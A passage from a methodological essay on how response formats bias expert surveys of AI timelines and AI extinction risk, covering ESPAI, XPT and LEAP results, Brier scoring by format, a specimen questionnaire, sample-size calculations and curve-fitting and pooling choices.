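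Practice with probabilities seems to offer little protection either. Trained decision analysts showed partition dependence, and professional economic forecasters reported less uncertainty after a survey narrowed its categories. Among households, the financially literate were about as sensitive to the inflation scale as everyone else. Superforecasters may still do better, because tournament organisers select them for accuracy, unlike the people in these studies.

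Already having an answer in mind is the best-supported protection against scale effects. Stocké's *The Influence of Frequency Scales on the Response Behavior* (2001) found very strong scale effects among people who could not easily bring the answer to mind, however carefully they thought. Among people who could, the scale influenced only those with both low motivation and low cognitive resources. Schwarz and colleagues found a hint of the same protection when students judged how satisfied a stranger was with her leisure time. Students who had first written down their own television viewing seemed to compare her with themselves rather than with the response options. However, the groups happened to differ in how much television they watched, so this result is hard to interpret.

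These studies are about habits, which people can recall. A ready answer about AI is a remembered opinion, and it may have been shaped by the format in which the person first gave it. People mostly discuss extinction risk from AI in percentages. A researcher who settled on 5% years ago will probably convert it to 1 in 20 when a survey asks for odds. The answers would be consistent across formats, but we still wouldn't know whether the same person would have settled on 1 in 5,000 if everybody around them had talked in odds.

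### Which kinds AI forecasters have

Most AI researchers know the subject, but their estimates in ESPAI still differed by 17 years depending on the format. Some already have a date in mind for HLMI, and probably fewer have a probability in mind for extinction.

Safety specialists are the most likely to have already formed an estimate, and their estimates tend to be high. Among 59 people at a summit on existential risks, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 25%. Someone who puts the chance at 25% can easily express it as a percentage, and is unlikely to answer "1 in 4 million" when asked for odds. The choice between percentages and odds should therefore matter less for safety specialists than for researchers who think the risk is remote.

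Superforecasters have practice at forecasting, but mostly on questions that resolve soon and seldom involve tiny probabilities. Nobody can check a person's one-in-a-million forecasts without collecting millions of them. The XPT gave its superforecasters months to form a view on extinction, so by the end they also had a considered estimate.

The very small percentages in the XPT do not prove that its participants were unconstrained by the format, because people who give such answers are evidently still affected by it. For AI-caused extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the AI experts' was 0.02%. The public's median for 2030 was also far below 1%, at 0.001%, and its median for 2100 was 2%. When the institute later asked the same members of the public for odds, their median for 2100 was 1 in 30 million, which is 300 times lower than the 1 in 100,000 (0.001%) they had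 given for 2030 alone.

LEAP could answer much of this question because its panel is mixed. In November 2025, one of its authors said that the panel's surveys had tested framing and ways of collecting answers, and promised to share more. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Surveys that used only one format

If a survey asks every expert in the same way, the answers can't show how much the format affected them. If AI Impacts had asked only for years in 2023, its data would have given no sign that the other format doubles the estimated wait for a 50% chance of HLMI.

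Readers also cannot use the size of the effect in another study to correct AI experts' estimates. Changing the scale halved the clinicians' average, and changing the unit made the judges' sentences about three quarters longer. If AI experts' answers are off by a similar factor, a reported 5% might mean 2.5% or 10%, which would not change most arguments about AI policy. But the clinicians were judging fairly likely events on a scale that went no lower than 1 in 1,000, so their results do not rule out a much larger effect on estimates of extinction risk.

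Comparisons within the survey are more reliable. If the same experts rate one risk well above another, or raise their estimate of a risk from one year to the next, the format is unlikely to be the reason, except near 0%, where rounding can hide large differences. Comparisons between two groups are less reliable, even when both use the same form. If asking for percentages inflates the XPT experts' answers more than the superforecasters', as the critic expects, part of the eightfold difference between their estimates of AI-caused extinction comes from the format.

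## Finding out which format gives more faithful answers

When two formats give median dates for HLMI that are 17 years apart, at least one of them misrepresents what researchers believe, but the gap does not show which. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) mentions that paid online workers also gave later dates when asked for probabilities, so the effect is not limited to one sample.

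We can't observe beliefs directly, so we can only test an answer for what ought to be true of a faithful one. It should fit the person's other answers, stay the same when they are asked again, help predict what else they say or do, and look right to them when they see what it implies. Once we know whether an event happened, we can also score the answers for accuracy, but a good score depends on what people know as well as on whether the format recorded it properly.

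### Contradictions

The easiest check is to look for contradictory answers. In the 2023 ESPAI round, Grace and colleagues collected 17,793 answers about milestones, each pairing three dates with probabilities. They discarded 555 because the probability fell over time, and another 117 because the three probabilities added up to exactly 100 and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These exclusions were just under 4% of the answers. The published counts don't separate the two formats. If nearly all the contradictions came from people who were asked for probabilities rather than dates, that would be decent evidence that their version of the question is easier to misread.

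Respondents can also give impossible answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments during 2025. One question was about RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems on which the average score cannot exceed about 1.82. Some respondents forecast a higher score, even though they could have worked out the limit from the survey's notes.

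Contradictory answers show that something went wrong, but consistent answers are only weak evidence that nothing did, because a person can make up three rising numbers as easily as three falling ones.

### Comparing with free entry

Survey researchers often treat free entry as the neutral format and prefer the list whose answers come closest to it. In the planning-horizon study, which asked Americans how far ahead they plan their finances, that was the mid-range list. But Zimmerman and colleagues also found small drawbacks to free entry. Few people skipped any version of the question, though the odds of skipping were 25 to 50 times higher with a blank than with any of the lists. Respondents rated the blank only about 0.15 points worse for ease on a four-point scale.

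ESPAI shows a slight sign of the same problem. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, but 90.3% answered the question people skipped most often, which asked how many years it would be until machines could replace AI researchers.

Free entry can't settle the dispute over HLMI, however, because both ESPAI formats already use blanks.

### Predicting other answers

If a format records something real about people, their answers should correlate with other facts about them. Zimmerman and colleagues tested this by looking at whether people had recently struggled to pay for basics, whether they had an emergency fund, whether they used a financial planner, and when they expected to retire. For each version of the question, they calculated R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the answers account for.

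The mid-range list did best on financial hardship and emergency funds, and the four versions tied on the other two outcomes. Its lead over the short-range list on hardship was uncertain (95% interval 0.2 to 9.2 percentage points). Its lead over free entry was more certain, with intervals of 2.7 to 11.5 points for hardship and 4.2 to 13.3 for emergency funds.

So the free-entry format, which is supposed to capture natural thinking, predicted worse than the list that came closest to it. This is odd because people in the free-entry group sorted their answers into 11 categories, while the lists had seven, and extra categories can only help R² within the same sample. Perhaps the sorting added noise, or the mid-range list happened to have its cut points where people with and without savings differ.

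The second possibility points to a weakness of the whole test, which checks only whether a format puts people in the right order. A format that doubled everybody's answer would predict exactly as well as a faithful one. The clinicians who judged violent patients ranked them almost identically on two scales but gave very different probabilities, and both scales would have passed this kind of test.

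One comparison does bear on the level of AI timeline estimates. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. Extrapolating each person's rate of progress gives a date without asking for one, and the median was 19 years. That is close to the 17 years researchers gave for HLMI when asked for a number of years, and far from the 34 years implied by the probabilities. I wouldn't rely on this comparison, though, because a single research area ought to reach human level well before machines can do every task, so a consistent researcher should give an HLMI date some way beyond 19 years.

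A better use of the same question would be to check, person by person, which format's HLMI dates track the extrapolated ones more closely. Anyone could do this now because the anonymised data are public.

### Asking again, and showing people their answers

A faithful answer should stay the same when the question is asked again, provided nothing has happened in between to change the person's mind. That condition is hard to meet with AI. When Zhang and colleagues asked 49 people from the 2016 survey again about three years later, the group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, and even if it had been, we couldn't have told whether people had changed their minds or were giving unsteady answers. The Harvard audience answered the same question before and after a talk, but an hour is short enough that people could remember their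 first answers.

A gap of two to four weeks between the two askings is probably about right. The second should also use the other format, because an expert who gives the same biased answer twice in the same format will look consistent. An expert who writes "50% in 20 years" in March and "30% within 20 years" in April has shown that the format affects their answer.

Respondents can also judge their answers directly, as Americans did in the inflation experiment with repeated choices. An AI survey could draw the curve implied by a respondent's three answers and ask whether it looks right, but none seems to have tried this. Many respondents would probably object that the ESPAI curves leave no room for "never".

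People tend to agree with what they are shown, so the test needs a control. A random half of respondents could see their own curve with its dates shifted ten years later. If 80% accept their real curve and 75% accept the altered one, approval is very weak evidence that a curve matches what the respondent believes.

### Forecasts that have come due

Scoring is the only one of these tests that compares forecasts with what happened, and two sets of AI forecasts have now been partly scored.

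The XPT results published in 2025 cover 38 questions. On three tests of language models, experts had assigned probabilities of 21% to 44% to the results that occurred, and superforecasters had assigned 7% to 20%. Both groups instead overestimated progress on climate technology. Direct air capture removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in overall accuracy between the two groups. The best and worst groups of participants differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, while the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

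The 421 people in the survey reviewed by Epoch AI did well on benchmarks. These are the median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
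| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Both sets of results compare groups of people with each other, or people with reality, but not formats. Nobody randomly assigned different versions of a question, so we can't learn from them whether a forecaster would have scored better with another format.

The revenue question contains an accidental clue about format. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, but part of that figure was months out of date, and the correct total was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI found that many respondents multiplied the printed figure by two or three. Doing the same with the correct figure would have given at most $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure can explain about $3 billion of the $14 billion miss. The rest of the miss came from revenue growing nearly fivefold in a year.

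### Scoring ESPAI by format

ESPAI assigned its formats at random, and the 10-year forecasts from its 2016 round can now be scored. Half of that round's respondents estimated the chance that each of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, would be feasible within 10 years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

Levermore (2023) scored the other half, who had given years, using the usual measure, the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been met by February 2023, compared with about nine implied by the answers, and calculated a score of 0.21. Making every date one and a half times later raised the score to about 0.27, and making every date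 that much earlier raised it to 0.29. Levermore left out the answers given as probabilities because none of the dates they referred to had arrived. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two formats since.

The published medians allow a rough comparison. If we join each format's points with straight lines, starting from zero in 2016, we can read off a probability for any date. Using Levermore's judgements and cut-off, five and a half years after the survey, the answers given as probabilities score 0.20 and those given as years score 0.22, which is practically a tie.

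By 2026 the formats disagree much more. The ten-year probabilities add up to about 13 milestones out of 32, and the answers given as years imply about 18. Which group did better depends on how many milestones we count:

| Milestones counted as feasible by mid-2026 | Score, asked for probabilities | Score, asked for years |
|---|---|---|
| Only Levermore's 10 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Also translation, reading aloud, school essays, the Putnam mathematics contest and publishable theorems (15) | 0.27 | 0.33 |
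| Also telephone banking and recognising an object after one example (17) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All 32 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The first row is almost certainly too strict, since it counts no mathematics milestone despite the gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The last row is too generous unless a robot can already fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant, which seems unlikely. The two middle rows are guesses at what a careful judge might decide. The definition makes this harder to judge, because a task counts as feasible if a leading lab could manage it within a year, whether or not any lab has tried.

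Two arguable milestones are enough to eliminate the difference between the formats. In both middle rows, each group's medians score worse than answering 50% every time.

I think the deeper problem is that a score of this kind mostly measures how fast AI has advanced. One surge in progress brings many of the 32 milestones forward together, so they are not separate tests. Whenever AI advances faster than people expected, the format that produces earlier dates will score better, even if those dates misrepresent what people believe. Suppose a researcher's real median for HLMI is 2045, the form shifts the answer to 2035, and HLMI arrives in 2034. The shifted answer will score better than the researcher's real one would have.

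One way around this is to score the milestones that happened separately from those that didn't. Levermore noted that AI had run ahead of the forecasts in writing and coding and behind them in games and robotics. A format that only shifts all the dates will do better on the milestones that happened and worse on those that didn't, or the reverse, while a format that draws out more of what people know should do better on both. In the second row of the table, answers given as years score better on the 15 milestones that happened (0.25 against 0.36), and answers given as probabilities score better on the 17 that didn't (0.20 against 0.39). A shift in dates would produce this pattern, so the 2016 data give no reason to prefer either format.

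**The 2023 round.** ESPAI's later milestones are more interesting but harder to score. The respondents who gave probabilities saw no date earlier than October 2033, so any score before then relies on the part of a fitted curve that lies below its first point. With that warning, the scoring would work as in this example, in which all the figures and outcomes are invented:

| Milestone, by October 2026 | Asked for probabilities | Asked for years | Outcome |
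|---|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments | 30% | 50% | Met |
| Fine-tune an open language model | 20% | 40% | Met |
| Install the wiring in a house | 5% | 10% | Not met |

The first group's score is (0.7² + 0.8² + 0.05²)/3, or 0.38, and the second group's is (0.5² + 0.6² + 0.1²)/3, or 0.21. If neither software milestone had been met, the scores would have been 0.04 and 0.14, and the ranking would have flipped.

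The two software milestones appear to have been met. Respondents gave each at least an even chance by 2028, and as of late 2026 AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The milestone of solving a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help is harder to score because someone would have to decide how much human help is too much. Respondents expected AI to reach it about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel.

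The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues may be the best to score first. The five-year date it asked about passed in autumn 2024 for most respondents, and an outsider can check whether a task has been achieved and made public. But so few people answered for each task that only a large difference between the formats would show up.

### Scoring ranges

Ranges can be scored without a curve. If people are 80% sure of each range they give, about 80% of those ranges should contain the true value. The share that do, called the hit rate, tends to be too low because people make their ranges too narrow.

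ESPAI's years format unintentionally produces such a range, from the 10% year to the 90% year. On nine of the 32 tasks in 2016, the median 90% year fell within ten years, so about eight of them should have been feasible by mid-2026. Levermore counted four as feasible in 2023. The other five are telephone banking, folding laundry and three kinds of computer game, and at least four of these must have become feasible since then for the total to reach eight. Angry Birds is a clear miss on Levermore's count, as its 90% year was 2022. The mathematics forecast was too late instead, with the median respondent giving AI only a 10% chance of matching the best Putnam contestants by 2031.

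The range question can take several forms, and a survey could assign them at random:

- Respondents state a range that they are 80% sure of.
- The organisers supply the range, and respondents say how likely it is to contain the answer.
- Respondents divide 100% among a full set of intervals.
- In a four-step question, respondents give the lowest plausible value, the highest and a best guess, then say how confident they are in the range they have just given.

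The second and fourth forms ask for a probability after the range is fixed, so a person who has named too narrow a range can still give it a low probability. In the third, respondents tend to spread probability evenly across the options. Hit rates would show in which form the ranges contain the true answer about as often as respondents expect. But measuring them takes dozens of resolved questions, and respondents can game them by giving very wide ranges, so the widths need comparing too.

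### The formats side by side

None of the tests shows which format gives the most faithful answers about AI timelines. They do identify where each format tends to go wrong and what it is still useful for.

| Format | Known bias | Evidence | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank for a date, with no probability stated | Unclear whether people give a median, a likeliest year or a safe bet; more people skip it | Nearly all of the 52 people who skipped the planning-horizon question had a blank | Pilot interviews |
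| List of date ranges | Answers follow the range on offer, and the last option hides how late people mean | 54-point gap between short and long lists of planning horizons | Rough sorting of opinion, with a second list for a random half |
| Probability by fixed years | Later dates for HLMI; the dates may act as hints | ESPAI's 34 years against 17; the order reversed on narrow tasks when the dates moved closer | Forecasts that somebody will score on a set date |
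| Year for fixed probabilities | Earlier dates for HLMI; round numbers; "never" fits badly | The same ESPAI gap; medians of 5, 20 and 50 years | Median dates, with a box for "never" |
| 100% divided among intervals | Pull towards equal shares | Extra cuts raised one stretch of the inflation scale from 13% to as much as 20% | Whole distributions, with two sets of cuts |
| Repeated choice between two ranges | "Earliest" and "latest possible" mean different things to different people | Closer to the true average and spread when people reported on numbers they had drawn | Respondents who dislike percentages |
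| Percentages for rare events | Little room below 1%; 50% can mean "don't know" | The public's extinction estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million in another format | Chances well above 1%, and ranking risks |
| One-in-X with examples | Answers drift towards the rarest example | Several people chose the lowest number on a shortened list | Checking percentages, never as the only question |
| Scenarios and labelled bands | Nothing beyond the end options; labels carry their own meaning | Harvard audience's average of 50.5%, where random ticking gives 50% | Following the same people over time |

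## Building a questionnaire that tests its own format, and reporting the results

Every format has a known weakness, so a survey organiser's best protection is to use two, assign them at random and publish both sets of answers. ESPAI assigns two formats at random for its timeline questions, but Grace and colleagues combine the answers in nearly all of their published results. The specimen below randomly assigns two formats for one timeline estimate and one risk estimate.

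### A specimen questionnaire

The dates suit a survey held at the end of 2026.

| Step | What respondents read |
|---|---|
| 1. Definition | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Count it as existing once it is feasible, even if nobody uses it. |
| 2. Whether | How likely is it that HLMI will ever exist? ___% |
| 3. When (fixed years) | Suppose HLMI will exist one day. How likely is it to exist by the end of 2035? By the end of 2050? By the end of 2100? Include all earlier years each time. |
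| 3. When (fixed probabilities) | Suppose HLMI will exist one day. By the end of which year is there a 10% chance that it exists? A 50% chance? A 90% chance? |
| 4. Check | This curve shows what your answers imply. Change any answer until the curve matches what you think. |
| 5. Risk (percentage) | How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction before 2100? Count humanity as extinct if 5,000 people or fewer are alive. ___% (decimals allowed), or tick "no chance". |
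| 5. Risk (one in X) | The same question, with the answer "1 in ___", or tick "no chance". |

Each respondent sees one version of step 3 and one version of step 5. A computer randomly assigns the two versions independently, so about a quarter of respondents get each combination and both comparisons can use the whole sample.

### What each step is for, and how it can fail

The definition comes first because respondents may otherwise infer one from the dates they see. Even a careful definition can change between the question and the write-up. In the Forecasting Research Institute's article on LEAP's AGI question, a footnote describes a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Panellists read a lower threshold, the 90th percentile of professionals, so readers who saw only the footnote would misjudge the forecast.

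If the organisers also ask respondents to describe a system that would barely qualify, that question should come last. Thinking about hard cases first may lead respondents to forecast later dates, as the questions about particular jobs may have done for FAOL.

The question about whether HLMI will ever exist lets sceptics say no. Respondents who answer 0% skip the questions about dates, but the analyst still has to count them as giving a probability of zero for every year. Otherwise the estimated dates come out too early, as they did when Müller and Bostrom left "never" out of their medians. "Ever" is hard to think about, and somebody who expects civilisation to last another million years may type 99% without considering whether HLMI is possible. LEAP's cut-off of 2100 is easier to picture, but it groups HLMI in 2150 with "never".

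Both versions of the date question say "suppose HLMI will exist one day", because otherwise a respondent who gives "never" a 20% chance could not name a year by which HLMI is 90% likely to exist. The AI researcher described earlier thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing, with a 25% chance by 2035, 55% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. If we suppose that HLMI will exist, these chances become 31%, 69% and 94%, and the analyst multiplies them by 80% to get the original figures back. If the researcher overlooks the word "suppose" and types 25%, 55% and 75%, the multiplication gives 20%, 44% and 60%, which moves the researcher's median from the mid-2040s to about 2069.

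The two versions also share a point, 50% by 2050, so analysts can compare them without fitting a curve. If the format makes no difference, the share of people who give at least a 50% chance by 2050 should equal the share who name 2050 or earlier as the year for a 50% chance. Answers cluster at both round numbers, so analysts should repeat the comparison with "more than 50%" and "before 2050". If only one comparison shows a gap, rounding is the likely cause.

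Showing people the curve catches mistakes such as the overlooked "suppose". Statisticians who interview experts one at a time often do this. In an example from *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017), an expert estimated how long he would take to translate pages of a book into Arabic. He thought the fitted curve gave too long a time for the fifth-quickest page in a hundred, so he changed his answers until the curve looked right. The Five-Step Method in *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs* (2017) has two such checks, one after experts give their best guess and one after they say how uncertain they are. Because the checks are separate, an expert who dislikes the curve knows which answer to change.

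The page should describe each person's curve in the format they didn't use. Someone who typed probabilities would read "this puts an even chance at 2045", and someone who typed years would read "this gives a 55% chance by 2050". On the chart, 2090 looks late if the time axis ends in 2100 but early if it ends in 2300, so the organisers can vary the end of the axis at random. They should also use the shifted curves described earlier to test whether people would accept any curve.

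Organisers should save the answers from both before and after the revision. The original answers measure the effect of the format, and the revised ones are probably closer to what people think. If a 17-year gap between the formats shrank to five years after the revision, that would be good evidence that respondents had noticed and corrected something. The evidence would be weaker if their answers moved whenever the axis did.

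For the risk question, the one-in-X version gives no examples, because answers tend to drift towards the rarest example shown. Without examples, some respondents will have little feeling for how small 1 in 100,000 is. The format can also confuse respondents because a larger X means a smaller risk. Someone who means 5% may type "1 in 5", which is 20%. After saving the answer, the page can show it in both forms ("1 in 5, which is 20%") and let the respondent correct it.

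The organisers should decide before the survey what they will publish if the two versions disagree. If the medians are within a factor of three of each other, the organisers can reasonably report both as a range. If the medians differ a thousandfold, neither should be the headline figure, and the organisers could publish only how people ranked the risks. Grace and colleagues preregistered their 2023 analysis, and a preregistration could also include the plan for disagreement between formats.

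### How many people it takes

The number of respondents needed for each version is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference between versions that the organisers want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers within a version. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

Estimates of extinction risk range so widely that it makes sense to measure them in powers of ten, so that 5% becomes −1.3 and 1 in 15 million becomes −7.2. Suppose σ is 1.5, so about two thirds of the answers lie within a factor of 30 of the typical one. Suppose the organisers want to detect a δ of 0.5, a factor of about three, such as 5% in one version and 1.6% in the other. Then n is 2 × 7.84 × 2.25/0.25, or about 141 people per version and 282 in all.

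Halving δ quadruples the required sample. Comparing medians instead of averages raises it by about 57%, to roughly 222 per version, if the answers follow a bell curve on this scale. An answer of "no chance" has no logarithm, so the analyst has to report such answers separately or use medians.

The σ of 1.5 is only a guess, and the required sample grows with the square of σ. ESPAI's organisers began the 2023 round with a pilot of about 2,000 invitations to find out whether payment raised the response rate. A similar pilot could estimate σ before the main survey.

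The table applies the same assumptions to some existing panels, as if each had been split in half.

| Panel | People per version | Smallest difference it would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, most widely asked extinction question | 660 | 1.7-fold |
| LEAP experts, second wave | 138 | 3.2-fold |
| XPT superforecasters | 44 | 8-fold |
| LEAP superforecasters, second wave | 29 | 13-fold |
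| A group of 20 experts | 10 | 75-fold |

Small panels can therefore detect very large effects. If asking for odds lowered superforecasters' answers a thousandfold, as one critic imagined, the formula gives a required sample of four people per version, or 16 if σ were as high as 3. LEAP has enough superforecasters to run that experiment in a single wave.

A small panel can't show that the format makes no difference. If 29 superforecasters used each version and the two averages came out identical, the 95% confidence interval would still run from six times lower to six times higher. The statement "We found no significant effect of format" would be true but not very informative.

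Asking the same people in both formats, a few weeks apart, takes far fewer respondents than using separate groups. If the correlation between people's two answers is ρ, the study needs about 141 × (1 − ρ) people in total, which is 28 when ρ is 0.8, compared with 282 for separate groups. Half of the panel would start with percentages and half with odds. A gap between the formats would be convincing evidence that format matters, but people may remember their first answer and convert it, so finding no gap would not be convincing evidence that it doesn't.

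Timeline answers need a different scale from probability answers. Dreksler and colleagues also asked AI researchers to predict what other AI researchers would say about subjective experience in AI. Among the 269 who predicted a probability, the standard deviation was 26 percentage points. With that spread, detecting a 10-point difference between two groups would take 106 people per group. Among the 248 who predicted a year, a few distant dates inflated the standard deviation to 161 years, although the middle half of the answers ran only from 2034 to 2060. Detecting a 10-year difference between two group averages would then take about 4,000 people per group.

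Analysts can avoid this by comparing shares, as in the check on 50% by 2050, or by trimming the extremes. Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing the highest and lowest answers, to see whether timelines shortened between 2022 and 2023. They ran it only on respondents who wrote in years, so the format was the same in both rounds. The trimmed average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4).

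### Fitting a curve to three answers

The analyst usually fits a curve to each person's three points, because answers given as years can't otherwise be combined with answers given as probabilities. ESPAI's gamma curves have two parameters, one that sets the shape and one that stretches the curve along the time axis. Two points are enough to fix both parameters, so the curve passes through the third point only if the person's dates happen to be in the right proportion.

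Sometimes a single gamma curve nearly fits all three answers. Among people who wrote in years, the median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%. A gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after 52 or 53 years.

Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. A gamma curve through the 10% and 50% points reaches 90% after 35 years. The respondent left a 10% chance that HLMI would take more than 100 years, but the curve implies a chance below 1 in 100,000.

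Adamczewski found that when a gamma curve fits a respondent's three points badly, ESPAI's fitting method tends to match two of them and ignore the one at 10% or 90%, rather than compromise between all three. This happens because the method minimises the squared differences between probabilities. A curve that overshoots a 90% point can be wrong by at most 10 percentage points there, which counts as a small error. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%, so the odds were 777 times too high. Adamczewski suggests measuring error with log loss instead, which penalises such near-certainty heavily. He also built curves flexible enough to pass through all three points.

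Adamczewski tried other families of curves and both measures of error, and rated the curve's effect on the combined distribution as "minimal". He says he does not fully understand why, but arithmetic explains part of it. If 15% of respondents have curves that overshoot by up to 10 points, the average of all the curves moves by at most 1.5 points.

The choice of curve matters more in ranges where the expert gave no answers. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) shows that three families of curves, including the normal and the Cauchy, can fit the same five judgements by an expert, allowing for some imprecision in those judgements. Suppose an expert's median is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2060. Both the normal and the Cauchy curve can match these three points, but the normal reaches 99% in 2084 and the Cauchy in 2368. Asking the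 expert to look at the curve helps only if the page shows its far end.

In the specimen, the analyst fits the curve to the answers given under "suppose HLMI will exist one day" and multiplies it by the researcher's answer to step 2. The curve then levels off at 80% instead of 100%, which preserves the 20% chance the researcher gave to "never".

### Combining many curves into one

The analyst has to combine several hundred curves into one. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few very late answers dominate the result, as they did in ESPAI.

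That leaves the probabilities, which the analyst can combine year by year with either the mean or the median. Here are three invented experts:

| | HLMI by 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| Moderate | 20% | 50% | 85% |
| Sceptic | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean | 30% | 48% | 68% |
| Median | 20% | 50% | 85% |

The median starts below the mean and later overtakes it, as Adamczewski found for every ESPAI milestone he plotted. The mean rises slowly because the optimist's answers pull it up at early dates and the sceptic's pull it down at late ones. The median would stay the same if the sceptic's answers all fell to zero, or if the optimist became certain of HLMI by 2040. This protects it from careless extreme answers but also makes it insensitive to carefully considered ones.

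Adamczewski chose the median because taking the median of the years gives the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities. He suspected that this was a theorem and asked readers for a proof. For an odd number of respondents, it follows from the same rule that makes the medians match across ESPAI's two formats when respondents have settled beliefs. For an even number, the two curves can differ slightly because the median is usually calculated by averaging the two middle answers.

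Another way to combine answers is the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies n people's odds together and takes the nth root. It gives extreme answers more influence than an ordinary average does. In Adamczewski's example, two people answer 1% and 10%, which gives 5.5% by the ordinary average and 3.2% by the geometric method. If the lower answer falls to 0.1%, the ordinary average drops only to 5.05%, while the geometric result drops to 1%. The method fails for ESPAI's timelines because many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single such curve can determine the combined result. For estimates of extinction risk, the result would depend heavily on whether the response format let people give small numbers.

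Adamczewski's results show how much such choices can change a headline estimate. His preferred analysis takes the median and merges the answers about HLMI and FAOL because he thinks the two questions describe nearly the same event.

| Analysis of ESPAI 2023 | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
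| HLMI and FAOL merged, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's code gives 2110 as the median for FAOL, while Grace and colleagues publish 2116. The 80% date is as late as 2843 because a large group gave FAOL almost no chance even in the distant future, which held the average down. The merged analysis includes all of these respondents, but its 80% date is more than seven centuries earlier, and seven years earlier than the 80% date for HLMI alone.

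The last row changes both the pooling and the questions, so the table can't show how much each contributed. Adamczewski rates the impact of both changes as high. He has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean, and moderate confidence that merging the two questions improves on reporting them separately. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends his analysis and points to the open-source code, so readers can try other choices.

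### One figure or several

The main argument for merging the HLMI and FAOL results is that readers tend to report only one of them. Six of the seven papers that reported a date gave only the one for HLMI. Adamczewski thinks it is largely futile to hope that readers will remember both, because one headline will spread anyway and people can choose whichever suits them. He also points out that Grace and colleagues are inconsistent, because they keep HLMI and FAOL separate but merge the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers.

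Grace and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the gap. Respondents may think of tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions suggest, or other differences between the questions may have mattered. If so, the merged date of 2073 describes an event that respondents weren't asked about. That date also depends on how the two questions are weighted. Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give both questions equal influence. Counting each respondent once would have given HLMI 69% of the weight and made the merged date earlier.

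Merging results can also make instability look like disagreement. In his proposed summary, Adamczewski says that experts disagreed substantially, with the middle half giving automation by 2048 a probability between 1% and 60%. He concedes in a footnote that part of this range comes from the wording and the format, and that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable.

The raw answers allow a rough estimate of how large that part is. Among people who wrote in years for HLMI, the middle 70% gave answers between 7 and 50 years for when it would have a 50% chance of arriving. On a log10 scale, that is a standard deviation of about 0.41 and a variance of 0.17. The other format doubled the wait, a shift of 0.30. Merging two equal groups that differ by that much adds (0.30/2)², or about 0.02, to the variance, so the format would account for roughly 12% of the total. A similar calculation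 for the difference between HLMI and FAOL gives about a quarter.

If the spread is similar in both formats, the wide band around a merged HLMI date mostly reflects differences between people. Some of those differences may come from people guessing on the spot. Still, the 17-year gap does not mean that format is the main reason experts give different dates.

Merging two formats of one question is easier to defend than merging two definitions, because respondents in both formats read the same description. Even so, weighting the formats equally gives the right date only if their biases are equal and opposite, and nobody has shown that they are. The most honest headline for HLMI would give both dates, such as "an even chance by 2040 or by 2057, depending on how we asked". The combined 2047 could follow for readers who need a single number. The organisers could publish the separate HLMI and FAOL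 dates side by side in the abstract, as Grace and colleagues do, and leave the merged curve for the body of the paper.

A single median is too little to report, whatever the organisers merge. Adamczewski suggests giving two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of only the year when the chance reaches 50%. Two points show people's uncertainty but not how much they disagree, so the summary should also give the range of individual answers. Murphy and colleagues found that uncertainty within each expert's forecast and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP.

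The same applies to risk. ESPAI's median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Reporting only the median would have hidden these changes.

### Reading a published figure

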